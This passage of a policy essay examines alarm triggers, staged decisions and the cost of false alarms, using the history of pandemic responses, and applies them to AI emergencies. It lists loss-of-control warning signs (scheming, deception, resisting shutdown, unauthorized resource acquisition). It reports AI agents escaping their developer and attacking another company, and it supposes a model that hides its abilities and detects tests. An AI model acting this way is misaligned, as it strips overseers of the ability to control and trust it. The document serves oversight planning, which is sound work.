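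The last pattern concerns harms that are always present at some level. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on whether harm is present would fire every week or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which accept that some fraud is always happening and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would mean about 70,000 more people, and could be a trigger even though the starting level is not.

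Before a trigger can work, companies have to agree on what they are counting and measure it continuously. In Gomez and colleagues' view, triggers depend on definitions, and definitions depend on data. The 2026 Ebola outbreak is a fair comparison because WHO took two days to decide, and the delay that mattered came earlier, when nobody was testing for the virus.

Developers hold most of the data on AI incidents and have the least reason to report it. Health ministries that fear trade bans also have little reason to report outbreaks, which is why WHO can investigate reports from other sources. An AI regulator could have the same power. In July, for instance, Hugging Face was in a position to report the attack on its own systems, whatever OpenAI chose to do.

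### Warning levels for loss of control

A regulator may also want a signal before there is any incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the signs that an attack is coming and then watch for them. The institute, an American think tank, lists seven signs for AI:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
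- manipulating vulnerable users or human operators
- deceiving people systematically
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring computers, permissions or other resources without authorization
- competently pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time.

Six levels, numbered 0 to 5, describe how common and serious the warning signs are. At level 1, researchers see the signs only in experiments. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 includes consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have failed and corrective measures don't work.

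The ladder has the intermediate levels that the PHEIC lacks, and most of them apply before large-scale harm occurs. But two careful readers could assign the same event to different levels. The July escape was a single incident, which suggests level 2. It also involved an attack on another company, which could count as measurable harm and suggest level 4 if an event has to meet only one of that level's conditions rather than all of them.

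The levels also have no actions attached, because the Institute for Security and Technology leaves specific countermeasures to later publications. The institute reports that all seven signs have already appeared in real deployments as well as in experiments, so the world was at level 2 or above when the paper came out. Reaching level 2 won't trigger a response unless someone has already decided what to do at that level.

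### A trigger for an AI emergency office

A government office could start with a short list of events that companies must always report, such as a confirmed copy of a model outside its developer's control, stolen weights, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test. Companies should report an event within an hour or two of confirming it, and the report should be confidential at first so that they lose less by making it. Many of the reported events will turn out to be harmless, but the office can handle that if each report leads only to a phone call and a check of the facts.

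Other events, including reports from outsiders and unexplained rises above a tolerance, would go to an official who must decide within a fixed time whether to call the leaders together. WHO had no such deadline in 2014. The official should record how serious the event appears separately from whether an alarm would help.

The office must also decide in advance what happens if its experts disagree. In January 2020 the World Health Organization's emergency committee was divided over COVID-19, which delayed the alarm by a week. Under an AI plan, if at least a third of the experts want an alarm, the response could move up by one minor, reversible step, such as closer monitoring or an hour's pause in training, and the experts could meet again within hours. Each step should lapse on a stated date unless someone renews it and gives reasons, so that an alarm doesn't stay in force for years, as the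 one for polio has.

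## Committing in stages: the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign

After an alarm, leaders still have to decide how much to commit to at once. In March 1976, six weeks after a laboratory identified a new flu virus, President Gerald Ford committed the US government to vaccinating the entire population. The government had never attempted this before, according to GAO's *The Swine Flu Program* (1977). Ordering the vaccine was the only urgent part of the commitment.

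The fullest account is Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, asked the two Harvard professors to find lessons he could use, and they interviewed most of the people involved.

### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976, many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, caught respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February, the CDC, the federal disease agency, identified swine flu in four recruits, including the dead man. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to this type of virus.

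Investigators eventually confirmed 13 cases at the camp. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, investigators inferred from blood samples that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives the figure as "more than 200." David Sencer directed CDC at the time, and Donald Millar managed the campaign there. Nobody found the virus spreading between people outside the camp.

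The CDC's outside vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these estimates. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. The advisers agreed only that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

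Three days later, Sencer finished a memo that went further. In it he called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and the choice "go or no go", and he recommended vaccinating the whole country within three months. Manufacturers faced a deadline, because they had just finished the next season's vaccine and would soon slaughter the roosters that fertilized their eggs. But injections could not start before the summer, so the decision to give them could have waited.

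The warnings became more certain as they reached more senior officials. When David Mathews, Ford's health secretary, asked how likely a pandemic was, an official told him the probability was unknown. The same morning, Mathews wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans".

Ford first discussed the $134 million plan in detail on 22 March, in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Swine Influenza Program Meeting* (1976). Two days later he asked invited experts for a show of hands, and every hand went up. Alexander was not there because nobody had put him on the list. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, later said the White House had seen no reason to split the decision in two, because everyone had to be protected before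 winter.

### Nine months without an epidemic

Field trials that spring showed a single dose did not work well in children, so officials postponed vaccinating them. In late June, insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine without that coverage. By late July, about 100 million doses were stored in vats. This unplanned stockpile gave officials time to reconsider.

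Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, sent the White House a list of options that included ending the campaign or limiting it to people at high risk, but he recommended continuing. Ford asked him whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds had been dropping week by week, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg observe, officials who called the probability "unknown" had no way to say it had fallen.

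In August, a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days it seemed like it might be swine flu. Laboratories ruled that out, but the scare helped pass a law that made the federal government the defendant in any claims about the vaccine.

Vaccination began on 1 October. In November, a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis. By 14 December, CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in vaccinated people. Officials felt they could not keep using a consent form that left out a risk they had not yet measured, and Ford agreed to suspend the campaign on 16 December.

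By then the campaign had vaccinated more than 40 million people according to Neustadt and Fineberg, and 45 million according to Sencer and Millar. In January 1977, CDC's advisers estimated that the vaccine caused one extra case of Guillain-Barré for every 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated, which implies 200 to 450 extra cases. The risk of dying was about 1 in 2 million, which implies roughly 20 deaths.

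The cost is less certain. Sencer and Millar give the budget as $137 million, slightly more than Congress appropriated. CDC reported spending about $103 million, but Ahart, a GAO official, told Congress in *The Swine Flu Program* (1977) that the total might far exceed the appropriation. According to GAO, the government had paid 11 claims by December 1978, for about $36,600, and another 2,959 claims for about $3 billion were pending.

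Storing the vaccine would have saved relatively little money. GAO's *Answers to Questions Regarding Swine Flu Program* (1977) shows that officials had set aside $100 million of the $135 million to buy it. The main benefit would have been avoiding the cases of paralysis.

### One decision instead of several

Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that Sencer had combined manufacturing, planning and vaccination into one decision and tied it to the deadline for eggs. In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, they argue that officials should have treated making the vaccine and giving it as separate decisions from the start. They also argue that officials should have written down their assumptions, including how likely a pandemic was, how many doses each person would need and who would pay for lawsuits.

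Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the campaign three times, in June, July and December. They had, but nobody had said beforehand what evidence would change the plan, so in June and July officials had nothing to compare the evidence with. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that mass vaccination could have waited for an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of an agreed size.

Many of the doctors thought it unprofessional to put a number on a guess, especially in front of laymen. One adviser, Reuel Stallones, pictured four boxes, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination programme. He thought avoidable harm occurred only in the box with a pandemic and no programme. If he were right, the odds would hardly matter. But the programme turned out to do harm without a pandemic too, so a leader needs to know how likely each box is.

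Using numerical probabilities would also have separated the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each chance had been 2% and the two were independent, the chance of both would have been 1 in 2,500. Mathews treated both as settled in his note to the budget director.

### Could the vaccine have waited?

Alexander wanted to make the vaccine and hold it until swine flu broke out again. He thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, supported the campaign in March but by June favoured stockpiling the vaccine. He proposed training volunteers in every neighbourhood, who could vaccinate an area within a day or two of the alarm.

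Sencer's staff thought this would be too slow. They expected a pandemic strain to be widespread in less than two months. Vaccinating the country would take two to three months, and immunity would take another two weeks to develop. One official imagined what people would say if there were deaths while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

The campaign's actual speed supports Sencer. In its best week, it vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that rate, vaccinating 150 million, the most that some CDC specialists had thought possible, would have taken 23 weeks. But there was no epidemic to bring people into the clinics. One sceptical state commissioner claimed that his state could have vaccinated everyone it could reach in six weeks if the danger had been real, though nobody tested that claim. The staff study that rejected stockpiling also assumed that clinics would close on Sundays and would have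 to recruit many of their workers after the alarm.

There were intermediate options. Britain planned to vaccinate people at high risk and keep a small stockpile, and researchers ran experiments to find out how severe the virus was. The American government could have done the same while its manufacturers were making the vaccine.

### The case for acting at once

Sencer and Millar argue that officials had a rare opportunity because they had found a new strain early enough to make a vaccine before the next flu season, and flu vaccines had a good safety record. A needless campaign would cost less than $500 million in 2006 dollars, while the cost of a pandemic would be "inestimable but astronomical". They write that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. They add that if swine flu had been spreading, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed the small risk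 of paralysis.

The two men were defending their own work, and Califano had dismissed Sencer over it. They say that CDC deliberately underemphasized the 1918 pandemic, but Sencer's memo gave that pandemic's death toll near the top of its list of facts. They also call the decision to start vaccinating because of Fort Dix "worthy of serious question and debate", and admit that making the campaign a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

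Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher who advised the government, wanted immediate vaccination and never changed his mind. He defends this position on biological grounds in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (Kilbourne, 2006). Two flu viruses had been circulating in the same crowded barracks. They might have exchanged genes and produced "a monster", or the more common one might have temporarily suppressed the swine virus. Flu also tends to fade in summer and return in winter, so a quiet American summer did not mean the virus had gone.

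This is a good argument against waiting for a second outbreak. But Richard Krause, who directed the federal institute for infectious disease research and had supported mass vaccination, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) that officials heard only of occasional cases among farmers in the American Midwest. They had watched the Southern Hemisphere especially closely because it was winter there.

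Suppose that in March the chance of a pandemic was 10%, and that a virus about to cause one had a 60% chance of showing itself during the southern winter. If it did not appear, the chance of a pandemic would fall to about 4%:

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 0.04

Even a 4% chance of a pandemic might have justified going ahead. Suppose a mild pandemic would kill 1 in 10,000 people, and the vaccine would prevent half of those deaths. Vaccinating 40 million people would then save 2,000 lives if the pandemic came, but the vaccine would kill about 20 people whether or not it came. Counting only deaths, immediate vaccination is better than doing nothing if the chance of a pandemic is above 1%. If a stockpile would save half as many lives because it would be used later, immediate vaccination is better than stockpiling if the chance is above 2%.

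So the officials' choice was more reasonable than its reputation suggests. But these calculations leave out money, the people who were paralyzed but survived, and the effect of a false alarm on later trust. They also use a risk of paralysis that nobody had estimated until the campaign was over. An official who made the same calculations in December, after nearly a year without an epidemic, might have put the chance of a pandemic well below 1% and stopped the campaign.

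### What officials could have known

Some of the criticism of the campaign is hindsight, but the main criticism isn't.

| Criticism | What people knew at the time | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| The pandemic never came | Nobody could rule it out in March. Researchers calculated only decades later that the virus spread too weakly to cause a major epidemic | No, this is hindsight |
| The vaccine caused paralysis | The head of CDC's monitoring expected some nerve damage but did not know how often it would occur | Partly, because nobody had decided what rate would stop the campaign |
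| Lawsuits held up the vaccine | CDC had proposed a compensation law in January, and an insurer warned a manufacturer in April | Yes |
| Three deaths at one Pittsburgh clinic caused a panic | About 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 died each day anyway, so some would die soon after a shot | Yes, because officials could have explained this beforehand |
| Nobody stated the odds | Most advisers had a number in mind | Yes |
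| Making and giving the vaccine were one decision | Alexander raised the question on 10 March | Yes |

A staged plan might still have led to mass vaccination in October, but Ford would have had a reason to reconsider the question, and in July he would have had an answer other than "unknown".

### Preparing and ordering a halt to a training run

The same approach works for other emergency measures. Planners split a measure into parts and give each part its own deadline. For each part, they state how likely the danger is, what evidence would make them go ahead or turn back, and who will review that evidence and when.

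Suppose a company is training a model, and a safety test suggests that the model is hiding some of its abilities. The staff think there is a 10% chance that the result is real rather than a fault in the test. Halting the run for a week would cost $10 million but, if the result is real, would prevent $50 million of damage. To minimize expected costs, the company should halt the run if the chance that the result is real is above 20% (0.2 × $50 million = $10 million).

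If there is a 10% chance that the model is hiding abilities, the company should prepare to halt the run but not yet give the order. Engineers save a copy of the model and check that the stop control works, lawyers draft a notice to the government, and a separate team runs a different test within 24 hours. Suppose this test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the model is hiding abilities and 10% of the time if it isn't. An alarm then increases the chance to 47%, and the company halts the run. A clean result lowers it to about 2%, and the staff stop preparing for a halt.

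| Stage | Go ahead if | Turn back if | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare to halt | The chance is above 5% | A second test brings it below 5% | After 24 hours |
| Halt the run | The chance is above 20% | Engineers find the fault in the first test, and new tests bring the chance below 5% | After a week |
| Abandon the model | Retraining fails to remove the problem | Outside experts show that the tests were wrong | Before anyone deletes the model |

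The company halts at 20% but restarts only below 5%, because people who want to finish their model will tend to interpret the evidence in favor of continuing. OpenAI's restart in the summer of 2026 shows the risk, since its agents escaped again in September.

Kilbourne's point about the summer applies here too. A clean result is reassuring only if the test would probably have caught the problem. If the model can often detect tests, the second test might catch a real problem only 30% of the time. A clean result would leave the chance of a real problem at 8%, and the company should stay ready to halt.

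An hour's pause is easy to reverse, so it can be part of the preparation. But if the model could escape within hours, a review after 24 hours could come too late, so the company should halt first and test afterwards.

The company should agree on these thresholds before training starts. In June 1976, state health officials argued that their plans had gone too far to change, which helped persuade the advisers to carry on. The pressure to continue a training run similarly grows with every week of computing the company has paid for.

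## Counting the cost of false alarms

The 20% threshold for halting the training run comes from a general rule. Suppose acting costs C, the disaster would cost L, and acting averts a share e of that loss. If the chance of disaster is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting costs C for certain, plus the part of the loss it can't avert, p(1 − e)L. So acting is cheaper when C is less than peL, or:

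p > C ÷ (eL)

If a measure costs 2 units and prevents half the damage from a disaster that would cost 100, it is worth taking once the probability of the disaster reaches 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4%. A leader who acts on a 4% danger is following this rule correctly, even though no disaster will come 24 times out of 25.

Most warnings well above the threshold also turn out to be false. Suppose a leader acts on ten separate warnings, each with a 10% chance of disaster, and the measures cost 20 units in total. On average, one disaster happens and nine warnings are false alarms. Acting saves 50 units in the one disaster, so the leader comes out 30 units ahead but still has to explain the false alarms.

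This treats each decision separately, but people may respond less after a false alarm, which lowers e. If each false alarm cuts e by a tenth, three of them lower it from 0.5 to about 0.36 and raise the threshold to about 5.5%. After nine, the threshold is just over 10%, so a 10% warning is no longer worth acting on. A leader who acts on 10% warnings should expect about nine false alarms for each real emergency.

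A leader should therefore count the damage to future responses before acting. Suppose one more false alarm would lower e from 0.5 to 0.45, and the leader expects to face one more 10% warning later. The false alarm would then add an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × 100, or 0.5 units, which raises today's threshold from 4% to about 5%. With ten such warnings ahead, the added loss is 5 units and the threshold is nearly 13%. Credibility matters much more for alarms that go off often than for those a government may raise once in a decade.

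### The 2009 pandemic

WHO declared H1N1 swine flu a pandemic on 11 June 2009, when 74 countries and territories had confirmed infections. The virus spread as widely as anyone had feared, but most people who caught it were only mildly ill. By late April 2010, countries had reported 17,919 laboratory-confirmed deaths. Many victims were never tested, and Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year. That is still far below what planners had feared, so the 2009 alarm was false only about severity.

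WHO's pandemic declaration was expensive because it brought into force "sleeping contracts" between European governments and vaccine makers, which Flynn (2010) describes in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, was writing for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national politicians from across the continent. He adds that some governments bought two doses per person on the manufacturers' advice. One dose later proved enough for most adults.

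Under these contracts, the trigger alone committed governments to spending. The trigger was based on where the virus had spread, but the spending made sense only if the virus was also dangerous. A right to cancel part of the order once doctors knew more about severity would have lowered C, though manufacturers would probably have charged for it.

Critics accused WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one. Flynn reports that some experts said WHO could declare it so early only because it had removed severity from its criteria in May 2009. WHO denied changing the definition. Its formal phases depended on spread, but one of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO took that wording down in May. WHO had the stronger case on its formal rules, but a minister who had read the web page could reasonably have expected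 a much deadlier disease.

Critics also suspected the drug industry of influencing the decision. WHO kept the names of its emergency committee secret during the pandemic to shield the members from outside pressure, so outsiders could not check their interests. In 2011 a WHO-appointed review committee criticized the secrecy. It also found that WHO had poorly managed conflicts of interest among its experts, some of whom had ties to drug companies, according to Medical Xpress (2011). But the committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, quoted this finding in a speech reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Fourth IHR Review Committee* (2011).

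Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 campaign, chaired the review. Its final report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), described a common conviction among public health officials that they should "err on the side of safety" when a threat is uncertain but could be grave. Fineberg wrote in the preface that "we were lucky this time". The committee did not evaluate whether the response was worth its cost, and the principle of erring on the side of safety does not specify how much caution is warranted.

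Flynn made the opposite mistake. He called some responses excessive for "what turned out to be an influenza of moderate severity", but that judges a June 2009 decision by what people knew in 2010. His stronger complaint was that WHO had been slow to revise its view of the danger as evidence of mildness came in. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) took up this complaint in a resolution that June. The threshold rule supports him on this, because p and L should change with the evidence, and a measure worth starting may stop being worth continuing.

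The American government damaged its credibility in a different way. Tevi Troy, a former deputy health secretary, recounts in The New Atlantis' *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* (2010) that in July 2009 the government projected 160 million doses of vaccine by the autumn. By October it had cut its estimate for that month from 40 million to 28 million, though it had known for weeks that the higher figure was wrong. Clinics turned people away, and the government later threw away millions of doses that had arrived too late to be useful. People who remember 2009 as a failure may do so as much because the government didn't deliver the vaccine it had promised as because the virus was mild.

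### France's masks

France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for about 65 million people. Fewer than 6 million had the injection, and in January 2010 the government cancelled 50 million doses. Opponents and newspapers ridiculed the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for extravagance, and both houses of parliament held inquiries.

The state had also built up a stock of about 1 billion surgical masks and at least 600 million FFP2 masks, which protect the wearer better. In 2013 new guidance made employers, including hospitals, responsible for their own FFP2 masks. In 2018 tests showed that most of the surgical masks still in stock no longer met the standard, and the health ministry ordered only about 100 million replacements. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the state had little more than 100 million surgical masks and no FFP2 masks.

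Many people in France have inferred, plausibly, that the ridicule of Bachelot taught her successors not to buy too much. But masks deteriorate, budgets were tight after the financial crisis, and the 2013 change was partly an argument about who should pay. These could have shrunk the stock even if nobody had mocked the minister. To show that the false alarm was the cause, a historian would need evidence that officials turned down a purchase because they remembered 2010.

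A similar story about WHO has less support. Some people suspect that its advisers hesitated over COVID-19 in January 2020 because of the criticism after 2009. But the advisers said they knew too little about the disease, and that is enough to explain why the committee was split.

People also miscounted the cost of the masks. Unused pandemic vaccine is worthless within a year or two, but leftover masks can be used in the next emergency, whatever the virus. Some of the spending that looked wasteful in 2010 was insurance that France still needed, provided somebody kept replacing the old masks.

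### Do people stop listening?

Tornado warnings are a good test of the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. About three in four tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms, and this share, the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used this variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal.

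That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) collected such data by interviewing 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. In their results, the odds that a person took any protective action were 18% lower where the county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher.

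Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result, with good reason. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach responded, and nearly a third of the people they interviewed were over 65. The mechanism is also unclear. Almost two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though in most of the areas more than half of the warnings were false. It is hard to see how false alarms that people barely notice could lead them to ignore warnings. Some other difference between the counties may explain the result.

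Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in online surveys of about 4,100 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person had acted on a warning. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. But this was a weak test of the effect because the surveys included few people from places with reliable warnings. On average, 87% or 88% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false.

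An experiment avoids the problem of comparing different places. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had 2,000 British residents play a ten-round game. In each round, players saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would pay for protection against extreme weather. Some players had an accurate forecaster and others had one that raised too many alarms, with effectively random assignment. In the last round, all the forecasts were accurate. After a warning in that round, players who had experienced the false alarms offered 305 points on average, compared with 330 for the others.

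The players with the poor forecaster had sat through about three more false alarms than the rest, and they offered about 8% less. That works out at roughly 2.5% per false alarm, a quarter of the tenth assumed earlier. If e falls in the same proportion, three false alarms raise the threshold from 4% to only about 4.3%. (The players had at most £5 at stake, so the figure may not carry over to a warning that closes schools or data centres.)

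Missed alarms had the opposite effect in the game. Players whose forecaster often failed to warn them offered more for protection, with or without a warning. Outside the laboratory, misses may also reduce trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who perceived more misses or more false alarms trusted the weather service less, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings. An agency that withholds warnings to avoid false alarms may therefore still lose trust when it misses events.

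An alarm system that goes off less often would also miss more emergencies. After 2011, American forecasters tried to raise fewer false alarms. By 2015 the share of their warnings that were false had fallen from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes they warned of had fallen from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. For every 100 tornadoes, that means about 68 fewer false alarms and 17 more tornadoes without a warning, or about four false alarms avoided for each extra miss. That trade may have been fair if most of the missed tornadoes were very weak, as one emergency manager suggested, but it would be terrible if the missed emergency were the escape of an AI system that nobody could recall.

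The evidence is thinner for pandemics. In *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, Maro, Fryback and colleagues (2014) assumed that a vaccine scare would reduce vaccination in later years by 10% or 25%. They drew these figures partly from anecdotes about 1976 and acknowledged that no empirical research had validated them.

False alarms may also make people slower to respond. A resident of Carnation, a town where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. In an AI emergency with a 16-hour window, a cloud company that waits to check could be as much of a problem as one that ignores the call.

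So false alarms probably reduce response, though by less than many officials fear. Nearly all of this evidence is about households deciding whether to take shelter after a warning. Ministers and executives, who activate fallback plans, may lose their jobs over a false alarm, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on them.

### What voters reward

Elected leaders have another reason to hesitate. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet the paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness averted about $15 of future damage.

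The public sees the cost of acting, C, but not the loss that acting averts. Suppose a politician takes the blame for the full cost but gets credit for only a fifth of the harm averted. The politician's threshold for acting is then 2 ÷ (0.2 × 50), or 20%, while the best threshold for the public is 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. If the probability of disaster is between 4% and 20%, a politician who thinks only of the next election will wait, even though acting would be better for everyone else.

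Healy and Malhotra studied preparedness budgets, not false alarms, and voters may not notice such spending. Closing schools is much more visible, and a minister who does it might get credit if the danger proves real. Still, their result suggests that leaders need some protection when they act on an unlikely danger. If the government has published the threshold for acting in advance, the minister can at least point to it afterwards.

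### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first, and it committed up to $100 million in free use.

Some people thought the alarm was justified. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called on policymakers to treat Claude Mythos Preview as a national security risk that needed urgent action. The British government's AI Security Institute reported a clear improvement on simulated multi-stage attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report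 on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who suspected the announcement was "overhyped" and objected that people could not evaluate the model for themselves.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models can exploit a flaw, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but so much money was spent on the search that older models might have found many of them too. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

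Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that both models were close to the maximum score on others. GPT-5.5's launch is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic could have released its stronger model safely.

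The restriction on this class of model lasted nine weeks. According to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Supporters of the restriction can say that it gave defenders time to repair their software, while critics can say that the quick release shows there was never much to fear. The absence of a disaster fits both accounts, and people also disagree about the costs.

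| Who | Cost of restricting the model | Cost of releasing it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lost sales, the free use it gave away, and its credibility if the danger looks exaggerated | Blame for any attacks that used the model |
| Organizations with access | Staff time to check and repair flaws | Less time to repair them before attackers had the same tool |
| Software makers without access | Larger companies got the tool first | Attacks on flaws they had not yet found |
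| Independent researchers | They could not test Anthropic's claims | Little, since they would have had the model |

Suppose the restriction cost $300 million, early attacks would have cost $10 billion, and nine weeks of repairs would avert half of that damage. Restricting the model was then right if the chance of such attacks was above 6% (0.3 ÷ 5). In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the title question. Someone that unsure about the model's abilities could still think the chance of serious attacks was above 6% and support the restriction.

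Critics who put the damage at $1 billion would need a 60% chance to justify the same decision, and could reasonably call it an overreaction. A company that restricts a model should therefore write down its own figures for p, C, e and L on the day it decides, along with what it expects to see if it is wrong. Outsiders could then check the reasoning without waiting for a disaster, and after enough decisions they could check the probabilities too. If a company restricts 30 models, estimating a 10% chance of danger each time, and none proves dangerous, either its estimates were too high or it got a lucky result that had about a 4% chance of happening.

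## Keeping an owner for the plan through reorganizations and elections

Figures that a company records on the day of a decision are useful only if somebody can find them years later, so keeping them findable is part of the owner's job. The owner also updates the plan, briefs newcomers on it, holds a budget for the work it needs, and can reach the person who would activate it. An office can lose any of these functions while staying open. For example, it may still have the plan's contact list but no longer have access to the person who would activate the plan.

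Long waits make the job hard to sustain. British officials put the yearly chance of a flu pandemic at 3%, which implies an average wait of about 33 years, or eight American presidential terms. An office with a 90% chance of surviving each term, much better than the record of the White House's pandemic staff, would have a 43% chance of lasting that long (0.9⁸).

### Opened after a scare, closed in a quiet year

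Roll Call's *White House preparedness for pandemic threat has faltered across four presidencies* (2020) begins its account in 1998, when Kenneth Bernard, a doctor, started working on health security for President Clinton. Bernard later led a small office on the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy and defense staff.

| Date | What happened | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
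| From 1998 | Clinton's White House set up a health and security office | Growing interest in health as a security issue |
| 2001 | President Bush's White House closed it, then asked Bernard to reopen it | A change of president, then the anthrax attacks |
| 2009 | President Obama's White House closed it and divided the work among three NSC directorates | A change of president |
| 2016 | Obama's White House set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense | The West African Ebola epidemic |
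| May 2018 | President Trump's White House merged it into a larger directorate | A new national security adviser |
| 2021 | President Biden restored it | COVID-19 |
| July 2023 | Biden opened a separate pandemic office, which Congress had required by law | COVID-19 |
| June 2025 | The last of that office's staff left | A change of president |
| July 2026 | The White House appointed one official to run it | A new Ebola epidemic |

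New presidents have inherited dedicated pandemic staff four times, in 2001, 2009, 2017 and 2025. Presidents of both parties closed, merged or emptied the office, each time within about sixteen months. The White House has had such staff for roughly 17 of the last 28 years, or 60% of the time. If a fallback plan had a 60% chance of having an owner and each of its other five links had an 80% chance of holding, the plan would work about one time in five.

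Anthrax in 2001, Ebola in 2014, COVID-19 in 2020 and Ebola again in 2026 all arrived while no such office was running. The table can't show whether the closures made those emergencies worse, because it includes only emergencies that led to an office being created or reopened, which can happen only when none is running. SARS in 2003 and mpox in 2022 are missing because dedicated staff were already in place.

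Bernard blames the habits of national security officials, who trained for conflicts with other states and see disease as somebody else's subject. Randall Larsen, a retired Air Force colonel, found that about 60 Senate-confirmed posts had biodefense or outbreak preparedness among their duties in 2015, but it was nobody's full-time job.

### Two accounts of 2018

Beth Cameron, a civil servant, was the first head of the directorate that Obama's White House set up after Ebola. In *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (The Washington Post, 2020), Cameron compares its job to that of a smoke alarm. The team watched outbreaks abroad and reported to a senior response coordinator, the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser. John Bolton became national security adviser in 2018 and, in Cameron's word, "dissolved" the directorate.

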